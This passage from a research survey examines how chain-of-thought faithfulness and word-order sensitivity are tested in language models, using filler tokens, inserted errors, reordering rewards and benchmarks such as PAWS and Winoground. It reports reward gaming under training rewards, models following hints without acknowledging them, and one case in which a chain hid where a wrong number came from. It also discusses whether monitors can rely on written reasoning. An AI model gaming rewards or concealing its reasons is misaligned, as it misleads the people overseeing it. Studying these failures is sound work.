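Dots did not help the model in the 2023 experiments, but a model can learn to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models with 34 million parameters to look for three items in a list that add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of twelve items, models that had to answer immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while models that first received a long row of dots were right 100 per cent of the time.

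The dots help because a model performs calculations at every position, including positions that hold no information. At each dot it can add one pair of items, and a later layer can check whether any third item completes the sum. The model can add all the pairs at once, so it doesn't need to write anything down.

On a second task, the models scored 93.6 per cent with dots, 95.1 per cent with written steps and 78.7 per cent when answering immediately, so the dots kept 91 per cent of the accuracy gain from written steps. The models learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written chains whose steps could be done in parallel. Training on dots alone, or alongside chains whose steps depended on each other, gave little or no improvement over immediate answers.

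Many recent models benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer competition mathematics problems without any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 per cent when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem. Nonsense Latin and repeating the problem worked as well as counting. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47 to 59 per cent, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler raised GPT-5.5's score on four-digit multiplication from 98.5 to 100 per cent, but GLM-5 showed no significant gain.

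*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides evidence that models do the calculation at the filler positions. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. When the researchers copied the internal results stored at those positions from one problem to another, the models' answers changed to match.

If a recent model gives the same answer after dots replace its chain of thought, it may have worked the answer out again while processing the dots. A shorter replacement gives the model less computation to do this with. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the whole chain with a single "..." and call the chain faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it doesn't. This test still can't distinguish a model that ignored its chain from one that can solve the problem without the chain.

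### Ignoring, correcting and carrying forward an error

The inserted-mistake test has a similar ambiguity, because an unchanged answer can come about in two ways. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, illustrate this with a problem about apples. The original step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The experimenter changes the 3 to 7 and the total to 12, cuts off the rest and makes the model continue. It can then do one of three things:

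- ignore the error and conclude that she has 8 apples
- correct it, by pointing out that the problem says 3 and adding again
- carry it forward and conclude that she has 12

A score that only checks whether the answer changed treats the first two as the same, because both end in 8, and counts both as evidence that the chain had no influence. But a model that rejects the 7 has compared that step with the problem and acted on the difference. A model that caught every mistake would therefore get the same score as one that never used its chain.

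Jia and Mu applied this test to three models from 2024 and 2025, using only problems each model had already solved correctly. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the stated reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard is the hardest of the three benchmarks for Gemma.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before damage | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
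| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
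| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

The first two models carried errors forward more often on tests where they scored lower. The same pattern held within MMLU, where the format is constant. Gemma carried forward 7.5 per cent of the errors in high-school psychology, where it was usually right, and 52.2 per cent in college mathematics, where it was usually wrong. The DeepSeek model, trained on the output of a reasoning model, carried few errors forward on any test. Errors near the start of a chain changed 33.5 per cent of Gemma's answers, compared with 22.5 per cent for late errors.

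The split between ignoring and correcting the error is much less reliable. A language model made most of these judgements, and they depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of Gemma's correct continuations classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. The main difficulty is classifying continuations that use the right number without mentioning the wrong one. When two people labelled 500 continuations, they judged that 86 of the 119 supposed corrections ignored the error. The table therefore overstates how often the models corrected themselves.

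Jia and Mu also compared the effects of problem difficulty and type of error. In Gemma's school mathematics solutions, 3.9 per cent of wrong numbers and 6.5 per cent of false verbal claims led to wrong answers. On harder arithmetic with many steps, 64.5 per cent of wrong numbers and 18.6 per cent of false claims did. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of error. This understates the effect of error type, since wrong numbers led to wrong answers more than three times as often as false claims on the harder arithmetic. Their analysis treats that arithmetic as the top level of difficulty but includes only the results for wrong numbers there, so they count the extra harm as an effect of difficulty.

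Some of the harm may also come from fragile solutions. When a model solves barely half the problems on a test, some of its correct answers are lucky, and almost any edit to the reasoning could change them. A harmless edit to the same step, such as rewording it, would show how many answers change for this reason.

Reasoning models differ in how often they openly correct errors inserted into their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave correct answers in 55 to 78 per cent of school mathematics problems while leaving the inserted error in place, and openly corrected it in under 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7 per cent of these cases and in 81.9 per cent on harder problems. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025)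 reports some self-correction in every model tested, including those without special training in reasoning, although all except DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy.

When a model openly corrects an error inserted into its chain of thought, the text still explains the answer. If the model recovers without mentioning the error, the text contains a mistake that the answer contradicts, so it is reasonable to call the edited text unfaithful. But because the experimenter added that mistake, the model's original chain may still have described its reasoning accurately.

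### Rewarding dependence on order

*CRoS* uses a scrambled baseline to avoid some of these problems. Its argument is that cutting a chain removes information and inserting a mistake adds false information, so a changed answer may be a response to the altered content. Reordering the steps keeps every step's wording. The method scores a chain by how much less likely its answer becomes after reordering:

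F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃⁽ʲ⁾).

Here s is the original chain, s̃⁽ʲ⁾ is the jth reordered copy, and M is the number of copies, set to two. ℓ is the log-probability of the answer given the question and one version of the chain, averaged over the answer's tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original chain and 0.6 and 0.3 after the reordered copies, the natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.51 and −1.20. The last two average −0.86, so F is −0.11 − (−0.86), or 0.75. If reordering doesn't change the answer's probability, F is 0.

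The researchers used F as a reward in GRPO training. Each correct answer earned 1 point. Among correct solutions to the same question, those with a higher F gained up to 0.3 points and those with a lower F lost up to 0.3. F did not change the reward for wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of Gemma-3-4B with rewards based on cutting the chain or inserting mistakes. They trained all the models on two kinds of puzzle and measured accuracy on five others.

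| Reward besides correct answers | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 37.0% | 20.2% | 1,331 |
| None | 41.8% | 18.8% | 1,890 |
| Answer changes when the chain is cut | 34.2% | 4.8% | 350 |
| Answer changes after a mistake | 43.0% | 16.1% | 754 |
| Answer becomes less likely after reordering | 46.8% | 34.0% | 1,762 |

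Of the competing rewards, the one with the highest accuracy, 43.8 per cent, favoured reasoning chains from which a reader could get the same answer with or without seeing the question.

The models earned the older rewards without reasoning better. Writing a short chain with little content can make a model's answer sensitive to cutting, because the model has to guess from any shortened version. Only 27 per cent of the chains trained with the cutting reward explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74 per cent of those trained with reordering. The reward for responding to mistakes penalised self-correction, and the share of chains with phrases such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18 per cent under ordinary training to 12 per cent. These results are the best evidence against using either test as a training target, but they are weaker evidence against using the tests for measurement, because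 a model that has never received such a reward has had no opportunity to exploit it.

The researchers also inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in a chain. The score for cutting ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the score for mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54, and the score for reordering from 0.07 to 0.12. Their conclusion that the reordering score is the most stable is less convincing, because the first two scores are shares of changed answers and the third is a difference in log-probability. Relative to its size, the reordering score varied more than the score for mistakes. Its highest value was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for mistakes.

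The accuracy gain also shrank in a larger test. With 500 problems of each kind instead of 100, accuracy was 44.9 per cent with the reordering reward and 43.6 per cent with ordinary training. A gap of 1.3 points on 2,500 problems is statistically significant only if one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than about one problem in nine, and models trained differently probably disagree more often than that. The gap was 1.7 points when averaged over five levels of difficulty, and 3.0 points with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. A small improvement seems likely, but the headline gain of five points is probably an overestimate.

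The hint test is meant to measure faithfulness more directly. The researchers added a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. Among the cases where a model switched from the correct answer to the suggested one, they counted how often the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Gemma before the training, the "strongest baseline", did so in 20.2 per cent of cases. Under a stricter rule that required the chain to name the hint's source or the answer it suggested, reordering scored 26.0 per cent and ordinary training 13.3 per cent.

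However, the model trained with reordering also followed hints more often. Its sycophancy rate, averaged over the same four kinds of hint, was 21.8 per cent, compared with 13.9 after ordinary training and 10.6 before training. If that rate is the share of questions on which a model switched to the suggested answer, multiplying it by the share of unacknowledged hints gives a rough estimate of how often the model switched without saying so: 14 per cent for reordering, 11 for ordinary training and 8 for the original model. The model trained with reordering admitted a larger share of the hints it followed, but it may also have followed more hints without admitting it. It also became less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

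### Whether dependence on order is a good sign

A chain of reasoning can be sound and necessary without depending much on the order of its steps. The steps may be largely independent of each other, or a reader may be able to find the answer with the steps in any order, as with the shuffled AIME solutions. In both cases F would be close to zero, even if the model could not have solved the problem without writing the steps.

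Wording can also affect F. "Subtracting those leaves 31" depends on the lines before it, so it could get a higher F than "There were 36 eggs and 5 broke, so 31 remain", which makes sense wherever it appears and is clearer to a person checking the work. *CRoS* reduces this problem by comparing only solutions to the same question, so a question whose steps are naturally independent doesn't count against a model. But it still favours the more order-dependent of two correct solutions, whatever the reason for the dependence.

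F could be high because reordering usually moves the answer away from the end of the chain. *The Readout Shortcut* found that small models rely heavily on the last line. Keeping that line fixed and reordering the others would test this explanation. Comparing valid reorderings with ones that use a result before deriving it would show whether F reflects the logical links between steps.

F also measures how a frozen copy of the model, from before the training, processes the chain. As training changes the model that writes the chain, F comes to measure how one model processes another's work. If the frozen copy can use the chain only when its steps are in order, the chain may have been a genuine calculation for the model that wrote it, or a rationalisation written in a strict sequence.

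### Dependence and faithfulness

A model's chain may be unfaithful even when its answer depends on it. *CRoS* describes a model that was asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and given a hint suggesting 0.24609375. The model, trained with the reward for responding to mistakes, wrote the correct expression, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the result as 0.24609375 instead of 0.234375 and never mentioned the hint. If an experimenter had changed the number in that line, the final answer would probably have changed too, so the model would have passed the test for dependence even though its chain concealed where the number came from.

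A model's answer can also depend on text that people can't understand. In the iGSM experiments, a model took a number from a jumble of tokens that no reader could follow, and damaging that jumble could have changed the model's answer.

The opposite case is a student who works through a sum on paper, loses the paper and redoes the sum mentally. The answer doesn't change, but the written working was still an honest record of the first attempt. The same can happen when a model can derive the answer again. It could even calculate the answer internally and then accurately write down the steps it used. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. Jia and Mu similarly limit their claim to whether the chain constrains the answer, and leave open whether it reflects the calculation inside the model.

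Dependence on the written reasoning is still useful to someone monitoring a model, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to put at least some of the necessary information where a monitor can read it. Jia and Mu see a dilemma because models ignore their chains of thought on easy problems and, on hard ones, follow errors to the end before anyone can intervene. Following errors is less serious if a monitor can read the whole chain before the model acts.

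The tests are therefore most informative on problems that the model can't solve without a chain of thought, even when filler replaces the chain. If the answer to such a problem stays the same after a step is corrupted, that is good evidence that the model didn't need the step. When the model can solve a problem immediately, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the written steps were unfaithful.

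## Follow-up tests for claims about understanding

If a classifier labels shuffled film reviews correctly, the words alone were enough for those labels, but the classifier may still use grammar when it reads an intact review. Tests that damage a model's reasoning have a similar limit, because a model that keeps its answer may have worked it out again.

In a partial-input baseline, a model sees only part of each item, such as the second sentence of a pair. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a high score shows that this part contains a cue to the answer, but not that a model given the whole item uses it. Researchers usually test whether a model uses the cue with new items in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. They can also change only the cue in a single item, so that any change in the answer comes from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs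 with Counterfactuals* (2023) recommends using altered items to test whether models given both sentences attend to the first. For example, an experimenter can keep the second sentence and replace the first so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on the second sentence alone will repeat its old answer.

A bad score on scrambled text is also ambiguous, because unfamiliar input alone can lower it, as O'Connor and Andreas showed by retraining models. The most useful follow-up tests therefore use grammatical sentences.

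### When a baseline fails

A dataset can be flawed even when a baseline fails on it, though researchers sometimes take the failure as proof that the dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with two datasets they built as versions of SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels.

In one version, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the second sentence can do no better than chance, since the same sentence appears once with each label. A model that sees both parts can score 100 per cent by reading the answer. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so in the other version they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence:

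| Code word in the premise | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. But the two code words together always determine it, so a model can answer correctly without understanding the sentences.

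A word shuffle would expose this code because it keeps both code words. But if the label depended on whether A came before B, the shuffled score would fall to chance, and the dataset would appear to require grammar even though it only required checking which code word came first.

SNLI has a milder natural case. A BERT classifier scored 70.1 per cent with the second sentence alone and 88.3 per cent with both sentences. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the first sentence, the premise, it scored 74.6 per cent, a gain equal to 15 per cent of its earlier errors. One item it had been getting wrong paired "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". Children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling at them, so the classifier correctly chose "contradicts". Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person, but it could also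 count as weak but real evidence about the boy. Either way, the classifier got the right answer without reading what the premise said the boy was doing.

### Same words, different meanings

Pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings test directly whether a model ignores word order. The words alone cannot distinguish the two meanings, so a model that ignores order must get one of the pair wrong. Once the sentences are shuffled, no model can work out from the words which one was the original. A model that still answers correctly must be using some remaining clue to the original order, such as a capital letter.

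In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. One program rearranged words of the same type within a sentence and kept the result if it scored as fluent under a language model. For example, the program turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Another program translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced paraphrases. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

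The table shows accuracy for models trained on ordinary question pairs from Quora, before and after Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs, before | PAWS pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31 per cent of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "same meaning" scores about 31 per cent. Both models started close to that score. The bag-of-words model stayed there, while BERT learned to use word order without losing any accuracy on ordinary pairs.

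BERT's first score therefore reflects what it learned from the Quora data. Of the roughly 1,000 Quora pairs with identical words, 80 per cent were paraphrases, so assuming that identical words meant the same thing was usually correct. A model that is able to use word order can still ignore it on a task because order rarely mattered in training.

PAWS has shortcuts too. On Wikipedia sentences, 88 per cent of the rearranged pairs differed in meaning, while 95 per cent of the back-translated pairs were paraphrases, so a model trained on PAWS could learn to recognise which program had produced a sentence. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels by also pairing rearranged sentences with back-translated ones, but this doesn't remove the association between rearrangement and a changed meaning.

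*Beyond BLEU* (2026) used PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, to test automatic measures of translation quality. BLEU, which scores word overlap, rated an English paraphrase above a sentence with a changed meaning 70.5 per cent of the time. A measure based on answering questions about the text did so 87.5 per cent of the time. In Japanese and Korean, BLEU was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. A language model's own accuracy on the pairs could be quite different from that of these measures.

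### Captions and images

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to models that compare text with images. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions with the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". The model rates how well each caption fits each image. An item counts towards the text score if the right caption gets the higher rating for both images, and towards the image score if the right image gets the higher rating for both captions. It counts towards the group score if it meets both conditions.

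The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would meet this condition 16.7 per cent of the time. The 2022 models scored near or below chance, whereas people scored 85.5 per cent.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score hides much of what models can do. Suppose a model gives one image high scores with either caption, perhaps because the picture is clearer. It fails the item even if it correctly judges which way round the captions fit better. Their matching score only asks whether the two correct pairings have a higher total than the two wrong ones:

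s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁,

where s₁₂ is the score of image 1 with caption 2. Chance is now 50 per cent. The table adds a rescaled version of each score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| | Group score | Rescaled | Matching score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B16, a small image-text model | 10.25 | −8 | 67 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 64 | 91.38 | 83 |
| People | 85.5 | 83 | | |

SigLIP has some sensitivity to word order, as its matching score shows, but it looks completely insensitive on the group score. The choice of score can therefore make a model look like a bag-of-words model.

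Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of 91.38 as the first result above human performance. Their method trains the model on its own matchings during the test, which can turn a correct matching into a correct group score. But it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image, while the people in the 2022 study judged one image and one caption at a time. After rescaling, the two results are level. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its scores probably understate what models can now do.

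Models can also fail on same-word captions for reasons unrelated to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 12.5 per cent of Winoground items had unusual or barely grammatical text and 19.5 per cent required complex reasoning. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a picture of a zebra. A fair test of word order would report such items separately.

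### Separating words from structure

Neuroscientists who study language often use a fourfold design that varies word meaning and sentence structure independently. Participants read sentences, lists of real words, "jabberwocky" sentences with invented content words, and lists of invented words. Researchers can then test whether shuffling causes the same drop in response when the words mean nothing, which they cannot do by comparing only sentences with shuffled sentences.

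In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) used the design to compare 16 language models, from early BERT-style models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They measured the distance between each model's internal representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated these distances across models. A high correlation means that two models tend to represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

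| | Real words | Invented content words |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence structure** | At least 0.48 ("The dog bit the postman") | 0.34 ("The blick dorped the plonter") |
| **No sentence structure** | 0.38 ("postman dog bit") | 0.31 ("plonter blick dorped") |

The top-left figure is a lower limit. Natural sentences with one word replaced by an invented one scored about 0.48, and fully natural sentences scored highest.

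Compared with lists of invented words, real words alone increase agreement between models by 0.07, and structure alone increases it by 0.03. Together they increase it by at least 0.17, more than the sum of the two. Models seem to agree most when familiar words appear in a familiar structure, an effect that a shuffle alone could not have revealed. Models also agree considerably even about lists of invented words, so much of what they share must come from properties such as spelling.

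Wu and Khosla also gave one model an altered version of each sentence while the other read the original. Paraphrasing lowered the agreement between the models from 0.47 to 0.44, and scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Swapping the roles in a sentence, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the agreement. Scrambling and swapping can both obscure or reverse who did what to whom, but only scrambling makes the sentence ungrammatical. This suggests that much of the drop after scrambling comes from the loss of normal sentence form.

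A model could distinguish the president's advice from the doctor's perfectly and still show no change on this measure, which compares each altered sentence with all the other sentences except its original. Both versions are about presidents, doctors and advice, so both are close to the same sentences and far from the same others. The classifiers of Papadimitriou and colleagues, which labelled the same noun as subject or object, are better evidence of whether models make this distinction.

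If a model repaired a scrambled sentence by restoring its order internally, its representation should become more like that of the intact sentence in later layers. Paraphrases did move closer with depth, but scrambled sentences were almost as close as intact ones in the first layer and then fell further behind through the middle of the network. This is evidence against complete repair in these models, although a model could recover the one relation needed to answer a question without restoring the whole sentence. With scrambled letters, by contrast, *Word Form Matters* found that representations of long words approached those of the originals.

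### Plausible and implausible sentences

Another way to test whether a model uses grammar is to keep the sentence structure but make the event unlikely. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) does this with sentences that nest one clause inside another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, and the hardest sentences have six. The implausible versions pair nouns with verbs that suit other nouns, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". To understand this sentence, a reader has to ignore the knowledge that waiters seat people and mailmen deliver mail.

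Their dataset, CenterBench, has 360 sentences and 9,720 questions. The table shows the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with and without reasoning before it answers.

| Questions and number of nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what, one clause | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
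| Who did what, three clauses | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| Who did what, six clauses | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Counting and nested links, six clauses | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Causes and consequences, six clauses | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Without reasoning, Claude relied heavily on plausibility to say who did what in complex sentences, and the gap grew from 4 to 38 points as the nesting deepened. This is evidence that Claude used its knowledge of the world to answer even when the sentences were intact and grammatical. Reasoning reduced the gap at six clauses to 3 points, but it opened a 13-point gap on the counting and nested-link questions, where there had been almost none.

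Claude seems to have followed some of the structure even in complex sentences, so Madhusudan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models abandon structural analysis for associations as sentences become more complex. A sentence with six nested clauses has seven nouns, so a model asked who acted on one of them would be right about one time in six if it picked at random from the others. Claude scored 43 per cent on the implausible sentences.

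The headline figure for Claude without reasoning, a median gap of 26.8 points across 36 combinations of level and question type, is hard to reconcile with Claude's accuracies, which imply an average gap of only 7.7 points in favour of plausible sentences. The median may have been calculated from the size of each gap, regardless of its direction.

Marking could also account for some of the difference. Madhusudan and colleagues checked the automatic marking of all the plausible answers by hand and corrected the errors, most of which concerned what an entity did. They don't describe the same full check for implausible answers, which contain more unusual verbs such as "neighed at". Questions about what an entity did had the widest gap, averaging 27.6 points across the models.

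The comparison with people is only a pilot. Three volunteers read each of eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of four levels, so each percentage is based on 18 answers about a single sentence. People did better on the plausible sentence at two levels, worse at another and equally well at the simplest. This is too little evidence to support the claim that people and models process these sentences differently.

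### Evidence from inside the model

Scores cannot show whether a model that gives the same answer in every order has ignored the order or taken it into account. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026), models solved problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that includes F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 as well as irrelevant rules. The order of the list doesn't affect the answer. Tao gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 100 problems in the same 50 orders each, then measured how distinctly they represented the orders:

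SNR = (variation between the averages for different orders) / (variation among problems in the same order).

The ratio's numerator would be zero if a model represented every order alike. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems. After Tao controlled for model size, the correlation for three-step problems fell to 0.47 and was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

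The better models therefore did not reach stable answers by discarding the order. This makes an unchanged answer weaker evidence that a model is insensitive to order. But the ratio can also rise because a model represents different problems more similarly. The orders may also differ in superficial ways, such as how many rules for F come early in the list. Tao acknowledges this second possibility and doesn't claim that representing the order causes better answers. Seven of the 16 models are from the Qwen2.5 family, so the models are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

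In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem at first to report the opposite. They searched Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters for units that respond mainly to one language. A unit was either a single neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many components, with only a few active at once. They identified these units first from normal text and then from text with the words shuffled within sentences, and measured the overlap by dividing the number of units found both times by the number found at least once.

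The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. It was lower for the sparse features of several languages written in the Latin alphabet. By contrast, writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters, without changing its words or their order, usually brought the overlap below 0.3.

When Verma and colleagues switched off the neurons that survived shuffling in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose to 2.79 times its normal level on Hindi and 1.12 times on English. Switching off the neurons that appeared only with unshuffled text changed it to 1.08 times on Hindi and 0.96 times on English. The surviving neurons therefore matter to the model's predictions, especially in Hindi.

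The units that Verma and colleagues looked for mark which language a text is in, so they do not show that the model ignores word order. A shuffled Thai sentence is still recognisably Thai. Tao looked for traces of word order and found them. An internal measurement can support a claim about meaning only if the feature it tracks would differ between two meanings.

### Form, meaning and invented languages

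Some researchers use scrambling results to argue about whether language models understand anything. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the best-known sceptical argument. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only to predict form cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because its training data contains only one side of it.

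In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which and eventually takes one person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

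The argument is about training on form alone, so it does not strictly cover models that also learn from images. A sceptic may still doubt that images reveal speakers' intentions.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* against the related view that surface regularities, such as which tokens occur together, can explain everything language models do. They described invented languages with rules that conflict with ordinary text to five models, without giving examples of correct output. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without reasoning, OLMo-2 and a Llama-3 model without instruction tuning. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

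One experiment tested whether a model uses rare letter pairs because they appear in its prompt or because it is told to use them. Two prompts contained the same list of rare pairs, but one asked for an ordinary English story, while the other presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's median output, rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the English story and 57 per cent in the invented language. If the model had only echoed its prompt, the two figures would have been similar. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

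In another experiment, the models had to follow each verb with an irrelevant one ending in "-qw". When they were also told to make the extra verb unrelated in meaning, the two verbs were less similar in every model.

In the hardest tasks, models translated between two invented systems, and their answers were compared with a key. In one task, "-qw" marks the past in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending changes the tense. All five models came closer to the key than random strings did. A harder version combined about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched a key exactly.

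Random strings are an easy baseline to beat. A scrambled copy of the correct translation would be a better one, because it would show whether a model had put the right pieces in the right relations or had only found the pieces. The exact matches already have the right pieces in the right relations. They are strong evidence that a model can apply new rules whose correct output looks unlike its training text, which is all Zimmerman and colleagues need to claim that such abstraction exists.

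This result does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because the instructions define the invented languages in English, and a translation can be correct without anyone connecting its words to the world. Zimmerman and colleagues show that models use relations among symbols beyond simple co-occurrence, but they explicitly do not claim that this amounts to human understanding.

Scrambling experiments offer support to both sceptics and defenders of the claim that models understand language. Some classifiers answered confidently when the input was unreadable, and on some benchmarks shuffled words kept most of the usable information, so a high score can require much less than understanding. Other models learn to separate PAWS pairs, lose accuracy under shuffling when only word order identifies a pronoun's referent, or follow grammatical structure even when it conflicts with common sense. These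 results show that such models do not treat text purely as a bag of words.

Word order is part of form. Bender and Koller expect a system trained on text to learn a great deal about form, so a model's sensitivity to word order isn't evidence against their argument. A model's tolerance of scrambled text doesn't support it either, since people can also understand "Is chasing two balls the cat". Scrambling changes the text, but the dispute is about how the text relates to things outside it. Testing that relation requires keeping the words in place and changing the situation they describe. Winoground comes closer to this than any shuffle, because the same caption is right for one image and wrong for the other.
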